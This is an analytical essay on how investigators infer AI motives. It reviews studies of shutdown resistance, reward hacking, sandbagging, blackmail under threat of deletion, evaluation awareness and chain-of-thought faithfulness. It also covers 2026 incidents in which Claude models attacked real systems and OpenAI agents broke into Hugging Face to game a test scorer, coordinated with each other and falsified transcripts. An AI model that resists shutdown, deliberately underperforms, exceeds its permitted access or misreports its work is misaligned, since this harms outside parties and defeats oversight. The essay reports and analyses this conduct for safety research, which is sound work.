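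This lets us check whether the model made a bad move because it was mistaken about where things were or because it wasn't really trying to reach the goal, which we couldn't do for the woman outside the café. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

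The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a random move can also be right on an inaccurate map. If the goal is diagonally across an open floor, two of the four moves bring the model closer. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which we wouldn't expect if the map captured its beliefs accurately. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single best guess about each position. The map explained more moves when they allowed several candidate positions, but a more permissive test would do that anyway. In preliminary experiments, changing the activations in a single layer didn't change what the model did, so it isn't clear that the model used the information they found.

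The study therefore offers a promising way to separate false beliefs from missing goals, but it doesn't refute Rajcic and Søgaard. The researchers had told the model which square to reach, so they were testing a goal they already knew. When they put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A map of the grid can show where the model locates the key and the goal square, but not whether the model has the key as a goal or has merely learned a habit of moving towards keys.

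## Attributing goals to AI systems from what they do

When a language model goes out of its way for a useless key, it hardly matters whether it had the key as a goal or just a habit of collecting keys, because it does no harm. The motive matters much more when a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it, an example from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The model may have been confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster. If so, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them would probably solve the problem. But if the model was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

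The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. To show misalignment, an investigator has to rule out several innocent explanations. The instructions may have been unclear, or the model may have taken the situation for a puzzle or played a part that the prompt seemed to ask for. The action is often about equally likely under all of these explanations, so the investigator needs other evidence.

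### Models that resist being switched off

The best-known experiments on this problem come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. The models had to solve a series of simple maths problems, requesting each one by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems.

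*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when also told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

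Models were less likely to obey an explicit instruction not to interfere when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect standing instructions to carry more weight. Some models resisted in up to 97% of trials despite the instruction.

The basic result doesn't show that these models want to survive, because a model that only wanted to finish the maths would have resisted too.

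Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate them with its own version of the test, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a trial as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown on its next step. Each row of the table covers 1,000 trials.

| What the team told Gemini | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
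| A shutdown message may appear, and Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown request comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the conditions in the last three rows, in 500 trials each.

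These results rule out a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, at least in these three models and this test. Such a drive should have appeared when the team threatened to wipe Gemini, and also after the maths was finished, when resisting no longer served the task. But a weaker drive that gives way to instructions would have produced the same three rows of 100%. The team didn't test Grok 4, which had been the least responsive to instructions in Palisade's experiments.

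The clearest instructions also changed two things at once, one of which was to explain which command to run. The team added this explanation after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the earlier failures were therefore probably attempts to obey.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models wanted to survive. It too interpreted the behavior as a drive to finish the task, as the title of its paper suggests. It disagreed mainly about how well clearer instructions work, because similar wording had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested.

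How reassuring this is remains disputed. A model has to stay switched on to finish almost any task, so some safety researchers think it makes little difference whether it values survival for its own sake. If it can work out that being switched off would stop it finishing its task, it has a reason to resist. The reply is that a model which takes its goal from the user's instructions will also take limits from them, whereas a model with a lasting goal of its own might not. Gemini's behaviour supports this reply, but Grok 4's shows that the limits may depend heavily on exact wording. All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may balance tasks against instructions differently. Thorstad adds that resisting did no significant harm in Palisade's test, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do if continuing its task would be catastrophic.

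### Changing one thing at a time

The DeepMind experiment is an early example of what researchers now call model forensics or model incrimination. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from 2026, describes a method that amounts to this:

1. Read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to get ideas about why it did what it did.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts if one feature of the situation changes.
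3. Change that feature, run the model again many times, and see whether its behaviour changes.

This is the counterfactual test of intention. Investigators cannot run it on Tom, because they cannot repeat the Friday on which he emptied the office fridge. They can run it on a model if the developer has kept a good enough record to restart the model from the same point thousands of times.

The researchers practised on six test environments in which models behave badly. In one, they asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to add an automatic error check to a software library and save its changes. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the model from saving anything. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of trials. Its written reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors "would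 be a lot of work".

Kimi might have been avoiding effort, or it might have misunderstood the task and thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If it had misunderstood, then when someone described the situation in the third person, it should sometimes have said that the errors ought to stay, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi does tend to prefer less work.

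The researchers had more trouble establishing whether Kimi knew that the user would object. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often when it had cheated, which is weak evidence that it didn't know. If this test would detect a model that knowingly cheated only one time in three, passing it lowers the odds that Kimi knowingly cheated by just a third. Kimi may also have suspected it was being tested or misunderstood the choice, and the paper leaves the question open.

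The other verdicts differ from model to model. The paper finds that reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones. Nobody knows the true reason for any model's action, so the researchers can't check their verdicts against known answers and rely instead on agreement between independent experiments.

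*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour seemed to have an innocent explanation. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when researchers fed it defamatory material about the company. This looked like deception to protect Anthropic, but the model had apparently taken the material for an attempt to hijack it and ignored the material, as it was trained to do.

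Some cases on the list are less convincing. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed somebody in 86% of trials when it faced deletion. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, and without that line the rate fell to 18%. The line greatly increased the rate of blackmail, but it can't explain the blackmail that happened without it.

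### The dispute over o3

The researchers had to soften their conclusion about sandbagging almost as soon as they published it. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. In this environment, a model reads a document before taking an arithmetic test. The document warns that if the model scores above 50%, the developers won't release it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Both o3 and DeepSeek R1 sometimes got answers wrong on purpose.

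The models might have wanted to be released, or taken the warning as a hint that the user wanted a low score. The researchers replaced the warning with a log entry. According to the entry, the developers had removed this information from documents that models can see, but the policy still applied. A model that wanted to be released still had the same reason to do badly, but the document looked much less like an instruction. Both models stopped sandbagging. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the behaviour.

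A researcher from an earlier study of o3 objected that, in that study, the model had sandbagged when a high score would lead to it being withheld or losing knowledge, but not when a high score would have other consequences. If o3 had merely been confused about what the user wanted, it should have been confused in those cases too. The team answered that the earlier prompts had mentioned release, so only a warning about release conflicted with them. The researcher then produced results from prompts that didn't mention release, and o3 had still sandbagged in many of them.

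The team accepted that this met its objection and said it regretted the word "fully". It now says confusion is consistent with o3's behaviour in its own environment but far from proven. It remains confident about R1, whose complete chain of thought it could read, unlike o3's. The objector had claimed only that a wish to avoid the consequences explained part of what o3 did.

The two sides also disagreed about what it means when an edit makes bad behaviour disappear. The objector thought that investigators who tried enough edits could nearly always find one that did this, and so could explain away anything. That is a good reason to distrust a long search. The team replied that it had designed its edits only to remove confusion, and had developed them on R1 before trying them on o3. This makes the result more informative than a lucky find, though the edits could still have changed something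 else that affected o3's behaviour.

### Six hundred thousand trials

Studying one alarming incident at a time makes it hard to tell how much of a model's behaviour is strategic in general. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied this more broadly in *Propensity Inference*, for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They built 11 environments in which a model could do something the people in charge would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends getting rid of the assistant. The researchers ran 23 models more than 600,000 times, varying 12 features of the situation independently.

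They called six of the features strategic, because they should matter to an agent that is protecting its own goals. Examples are a threat to replace the model, a human review of its actions, and whether its misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions not to do anything misaligned. The analysis then estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour:

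$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\,b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model misbehaves, $b$ is a starting level for that model in that environment, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature. Adding a feature with effect $c$ multiplies the odds by $e^c$. A conflict between the model's goal and the humans' goals multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate of misbehaviour to about 14%, or a 50% rate to 60%. Giving the model an explicit goal had a similar effect.

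Strategic and non-strategic features mattered about equally, and the strategic share didn't change with the models' capability. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, though individual models varied a good deal.

UK AISI's own summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, takes the results as support for the view that earlier alarming examples partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper avoids calling the behaviour misaligned, because other explanations often remain possible, and this caution seems right. A model told to promote "global coordination" that then hides a message to protect that aim may be following an instruction too eagerly, yet the study counts a stated goal as a strategic feature. The equal split also depends on which 12 features the researchers chose, and a different 12 might have produced a split of 70 to 30.

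The study is more persuasive on a problem with how researchers find bad behaviour. The models behaved well in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers had to keep adjusting the environments until the models misbehaved. Suppose a researcher does this with a scenario that includes a threat to the model, and stops at the first version that produces misbehaviour. Almost any further change, including removing the threat, will probably reduce the misbehaviour, because the researcher selected that version for its high rate. Comparing the versions with and without the threat would make the threat look important even if it wasn't.

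Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To limit it, they tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried. That would make the problem much smaller there, but Palisade accepts that outsiders can't easily know how long a team searched.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

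In the 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild apes. Then he recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs, with no grammar, begging for an orange.

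Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the same mistakes in research on whether AI models scheme, that is, secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They criticise this research for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking proper comparison conditions, using words like "scheming" too freely, and rarely saying in advance what would count against the hypothesis. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then showed it that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, which the researchers described as scheming. The instruction could have prompted that behaviour much as Nim's trainers prompted his signs.

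The criticism doesn't rule out that models scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues say they want better experiments because the danger may be real. The comparison with apes is also limited, because Nim's achievements disappeared under careful observation, whereas o3's sandbagging remained when researchers varied the prompt and added comparison conditions. Some of the studies above, including one from the critics' own institute, do what the critics asked for. The critics' complaint about theory is still reasonable, since AISI's researchers admit that they can't define "strategic" precisely.

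Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why better experiments may not be enough to identify deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds just by looking like a stick. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Only behavior like a poker player's bluff clearly depends on what someone else thinks.

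We could test the dog by having its owner look sceptical. If it goes on whining in the same way, it is probably repeating a trick. Investigators can test a model in a similar way, but they face two further problems. First, a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a deceptive character because the prompt seems to call for one. Second, the prompt may change what the model believes. If a model calls something true in one conversation and false in another, it may be lying in the second, or it may have changed its belief because of the second prompt.

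### Does a model have beliefs to be wrong about?

All of this assumes that talk of a model's beliefs makes sense. In September, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. They asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet.

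If a model has something like a belief about a patient, a single number should account for all 16 answers. A model that treats kidney disease as 70% likely should give that probability when asked, recommend the test, and accept a bet at good odds. The researchers inferred that number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the method also worked well on types of question and subject areas that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

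This is good evidence for treating capable models as having beliefs in Dennett's sense, in which a belief is whatever lets us predict behaviour reliably. It partly answers the doubts of Smith and colleagues by replacing the question of what a model "really" believes with one that experiments can settle. But the cases all concerned simple yes-or-no facts, and the models had little reason to hide anything. The study doesn't show what a model wants, or whether an observer could still recover its beliefs if it were trying to mislead. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change considerably as it reasons, so its beliefs at the start of a long task may differ from its beliefs when it acts.

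### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as people do when they know someone is watching. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models could tell test conversations from real ones with high accuracy.

A badly behaved model may behave well during tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the situations it believes are real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and recognizes nine out of ten tests. It will then misbehave in only 4% of test runs. A single clean run is very weak evidence that a model is harmless, because this model would produce one 96% of the time and a harmless model always would. More runs help if the model sometimes fails to notice the test, but if it notices every time, even a million clean runs can't distinguish it from a harmless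 model.

Evaluation awareness can also make a harmless model look dangerous. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research in which Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour and deliberately produced it. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini wondered in 33% of its failures whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. After receiving a warning, it failed less often, but it wondered this in 89% of the remaining failures. The researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game might assume that the real puzzle is how to take it anyway.

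This also weakens the experiment's most reassuring result, that Gemini complied every time the team said it would be wiped. If Gemini didn't believe the threat, it had nothing to lose by complying.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

We know about these suspicions only because Gemini wrote them down in its chain of thought. A chain of thought is often the best source of ideas about why a model acted, but it is much weaker as proof, because a model can leave out what influenced it.

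Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases. Some people have interpreted such omissions as attempts to deceive, but they could equally mean that the written reasoning is an incomplete record of what produced the answer, just as a shopper may not know that the music in a shop influenced what they bought.

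A chain of thought can also contain reasons that made little difference to what the model did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that, in the blackmail scenario, one group of researchers found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the model blackmailed someone. An observer who had read only those sentences would have been confident that self-preservation was the motive, but would probably have been wrong.

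Smith and colleagues think the chain of thought is a sound basis for judging deception in current models but may not remain one. Investigators can check a chain of thought by changing its content or its subject and seeing whether the model acts differently. That check led one company to revise its account of its own models.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' task was to break into a practice target and find a piece of secret information. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The next section covers a separate intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

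At first, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed that the real targets were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that the models often said so in their chains of thought. In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident, the company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

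The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from the network, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

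That gap overstates the bias somewhat. The model in the incident had read that it had no internet access, which gave it a good reason to expect a simulation at first, and nobody asked it about each result. But it did address whether it was in a simulation. In 72% of its actions, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and it even treated the security scanners that installed its package as actors in the exercise.

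A second experiment tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. The investigators went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had been going ahead only because it was confident that it was in a simulation, it should have stopped more often once it had doubts.

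The model did stop uploading by the original route when a message stated that the system was on the public internet, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated place to upload the package. So whether the target was real affected what it did, but apparently only when it was nearly certain of the answer. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder had just appeared, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. The investigators suspect that the model continued partly because it had already started.

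Claude Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation. It had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and its chain of thought said plainly that the company's website was real. The investigators changed what it saw and measured how often it went on to interact with the company's system:

| What the investigators added | Share of reruns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
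| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as we'd expect if Opus 4.7 already knew. Evidence about permission made a large difference, so the model had probably assumed it was allowed to attack. When asked directly, it claimed 75% of the time that it was authorised, but it always withdrew the claim when asked who had given permission.

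The company concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to pursue the task even when it might cause harm. It found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. It still calls this behaviour misalignment, using the word to cover more than secretly pursuing an aim of one's own. The harm to outsiders seems to have been an unintended side effect that Mythos 5 had some reason to foresee.

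The investigators also looked for signs of hidden doubts in the models' internal activity. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and the tool can produce made-up details. The company says it still trusts chains of thought and follow-up questions more than reruns of edited transcripts, because researchers have more experience with the first two methods. That is hard to reconcile with the Mythos 5 case, where the chain of thought supported the first, mistaken account and the reruns did most to correct it. One of the company's automated monitors would have made the same mistake, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

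To find out how newer models would behave, the company simulated the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to the transcripts and the company's staff.

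## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: who did it and why

In July 2026, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did, but not who was behind it or why. Anthropic's investigators had at least known which models they were asking about. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out who was responsible within days, and by late August outside researchers had studied the intruders' written reasoning. We can therefore compare what people concluded from the intruders' actions alone with what they found once they could read that reasoning.

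### A recognisable kind of attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived computing environments over a weekend, or about one event every ten seconds.

The rate shows only that the attack was automated, since a simple script can send requests much faster. The attacker's methods were more informative, and Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later described them at a conference in Helsinki. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of his talk, the security team saw many attempts at once, some of them clumsy. The team soon realized from the parallel attempts and unusual methods that this was not an ordinary human attack. Wolf was speaking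 with hindsight, but the company had said much the same on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible.

Hugging Face was more cautious about which model powered the agents. It said it didn't know, but that it could have been a jailbroken hosted model (a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

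The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and nobody there had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Both of Hugging Face's possibilities were wrong. They suggest an outsider who had got hold of a model and wanted to break in, and, as in the de Berk case, they left out the hypothesis that no such person existed.

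It would be unfair to criticize Hugging Face much for this, because it gave no probabilities and accused nobody. It had also noticed that the agents seemed to be running on software built for security research, which was close to the truth. But criminals can use that software too, so Hugging Face couldn't tell from this whether a laboratory or a criminal was responsible.

### Two investigations meet

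OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to unusual activity by agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into pieces of software. Nothing yet connected this activity with Hugging Face.

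The next day, OpenAI's staff searched files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They found credentials that let programs log in to Hugging Face, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* presents this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

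The match was not conclusive. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset, where another intruder could have found them. Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution. OpenAI's report says only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an internal OpenAI server and the storage account, and these two matches made the connection much stronger. Since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, there might have been an innocent explanation for contact from its server. The account is harder to explain innocently, because it belonged to a user of a third company and had turned up in both investigations.

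For example, suppose that before Hugging Face replied, OpenAI's staff put the chance that their agents were responsible at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that after an unrelated break-in, there was a 1 in 50 chance that Hugging Face would already have replaced two of the credentials. The reply then raises the odds to 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%. If an unrelated attacker had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the same storage account, the odds become 50,000 to 19, which is over 99.9%. (This treats the two matches as independent, and as certain if the incidents were the same.)

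The attack's style was therefore class evidence, and the matching records were the linking evidence. OpenAI could then consult its own transcripts of what the agents had done. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) at first attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Outside investigators estimated that this prototype powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

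Hugging Face had to correct its account too. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents had broken into a system labelled CyberGym, the name of another security test. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that an unknown third party had set up that system and given it the label. A system's name is therefore weak evidence of who runs it. Hugging Face also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test.

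The technical report also describes earlier activity on Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials there to look for a missing file, and later to create a repository. An observer judging by style would probably have taken this for the start of the July attack, since it involved the same company's agents, the same target and similar behaviour. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a connection and that the activity on 26 May came from an unrelated research project. The May activity and the July attack may still have a common cause, because the prototype was in training while agents were leaving their test environments in this way. No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's view, because the outside investigation covered only events from 26 June onwards.

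### Stealing the answers

In each task of the ExploitGym test, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and had broken in to get them. It wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

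Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion in a technical timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its view that the agent carried out the whole intrusion to try to cheat the evaluation. However, OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's analysis, so the two companies didn't reach their conclusions independently.

Stealing the answers was a sensible first guess at the motive. If a student is stuck on an exam and breaks into the office where the answers may be, most people will infer that the student wants the answers, which assumes the student doesn't already have them.

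### The agents already had the answers

On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported a different main motive. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. The order of events is much of the reason:

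| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task asks other agents for help on an unauthorised message board |
| Within hours | Agents on the board work out how to produce the flag for any task |
| 9 July | The agent that started the board finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with another model's attempts at a similar test, and asks for a way in |
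| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same time, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them if they had found a flag in the wrong way. So instead of simply handing in the flags, they looked for a general method of fooling the scorer, and hoped that records of other agents' attempts would show them how the scorer was built.

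By 9 July, most of the agents could get their flag whenever they liked, yet two days later hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. If they had wanted only the flag, they would have had no reason to attack. This comes close to the earlier test of intention, which treats an effect as guaranteed.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting what they had. Asking who benefited from the attack would not have helped an observer identify the attackers, because even they didn't benefit. Their behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows about their false belief.

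### More than one motive

OpenAI published its own longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. It still describes looking up solutions as "a primary driver" of the incident, but also says that beliefs about the scorer led agents to keep working on the attack days after they had the correct flag.

The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, and each may be right about a different stage. Some agents first went onto the internet looking for solutions, and their aims changed as they learned more. A model with one fixed goal explains this kind of behaviour poorly, as it did in the experiments with the alien in the maze.

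The agents also had different aims. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. One of the main organisers hoped to do more than learn about the scorer. It thought Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software the agents were supposed to attack, which would let them replace that software with an easier version. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face, which is fairly good evidence that replacing the software had been its aim there.

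Many agents that joined later recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. One agent hesitated over doing unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Asking what "the attacker" wanted mistakenly treats these agents as a single actor, just as asking what San Francisco's homelessness "system" wants treats many actors as one.

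The agents on the board did have one thing in common, which is that they were stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. (ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the permitted route. OpenAI's lower figure of 22% may reflect the fact that its scorer accepted flags found in other ways.)

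This suggests that the agents were responding to tasks they couldn't finish and not just looking for things to break into. Agents with easier tasks may not have been more scrupulous, since they had less reason to look for a workaround. The setting also mattered. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Anyone who concludes from the July attack alone that these models are simply inclined to hack makes the same mistake as the readers who judged the assigned essays on Castro.

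A third account of the motive appeared in October. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article that cites The New York Times, says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to hide that they had cheated. This is partly right, because agents that had already seen a flag expected the scorer to disqualify them, and many wanted to remove the evidence from their transcripts. But "hide" suggests that they worried about people finding out. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about the automatic scorer, not humans.

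The same article reports an argument by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They point out that an agent which couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or tried to cheat and got caught. Suppose that passing is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, and that cheating works with probability $p$. Admitting failure is then worth 0 and cheating is worth $p$, so even a tiny chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. If getting caught cost an extra $c$, cheating would pay only when

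$$p > c(1 - p)$$

With $c = 1$, an agent would need a better than even chance of getting away with it.

Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. It helps explain why they tried to cheat at all, but not why they went to Hugging Face, because the incentive is the same for every method of cheating. It also fits the scorer the agents imagined better than the one OpenAI used, which wouldn't have caught them.

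### How reliable is the August finding?

OpenAI had been investigating for two days when it gave its first explanation. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. A chain of thought can omit what influenced a model, but here the agents' actions support the same explanation. They assigned one another work on the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to find out how it behaved. An agent that was only trying to get the answer to its own task would have had no reason to do that.

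The sample of transcripts improved during the investigation. For their first two visits to OpenAI's offices, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that behaved well would be missing from such a sample, which is also the problem with the list of suspicious incidents in the de Berk case. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

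The extra data helped Wijk and colleagues correct at least one misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of some large project, but it was part of the name of one of the main organisers.

They couldn't run experiments like those Anthropic's investigators ran on Mythos 5, because OpenAI had locked the research prototype away and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The conclusion about motive therefore depends only on reading what the agents wrote and did.

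The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but skilful falsification is harder to notice, so the true share could be higher. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought, and one agent wondered whether anybody was recording its thoughts. In this case, the written reasoning may be more trustworthy than the record of the agents' actions, although we would usually expect the opposite.

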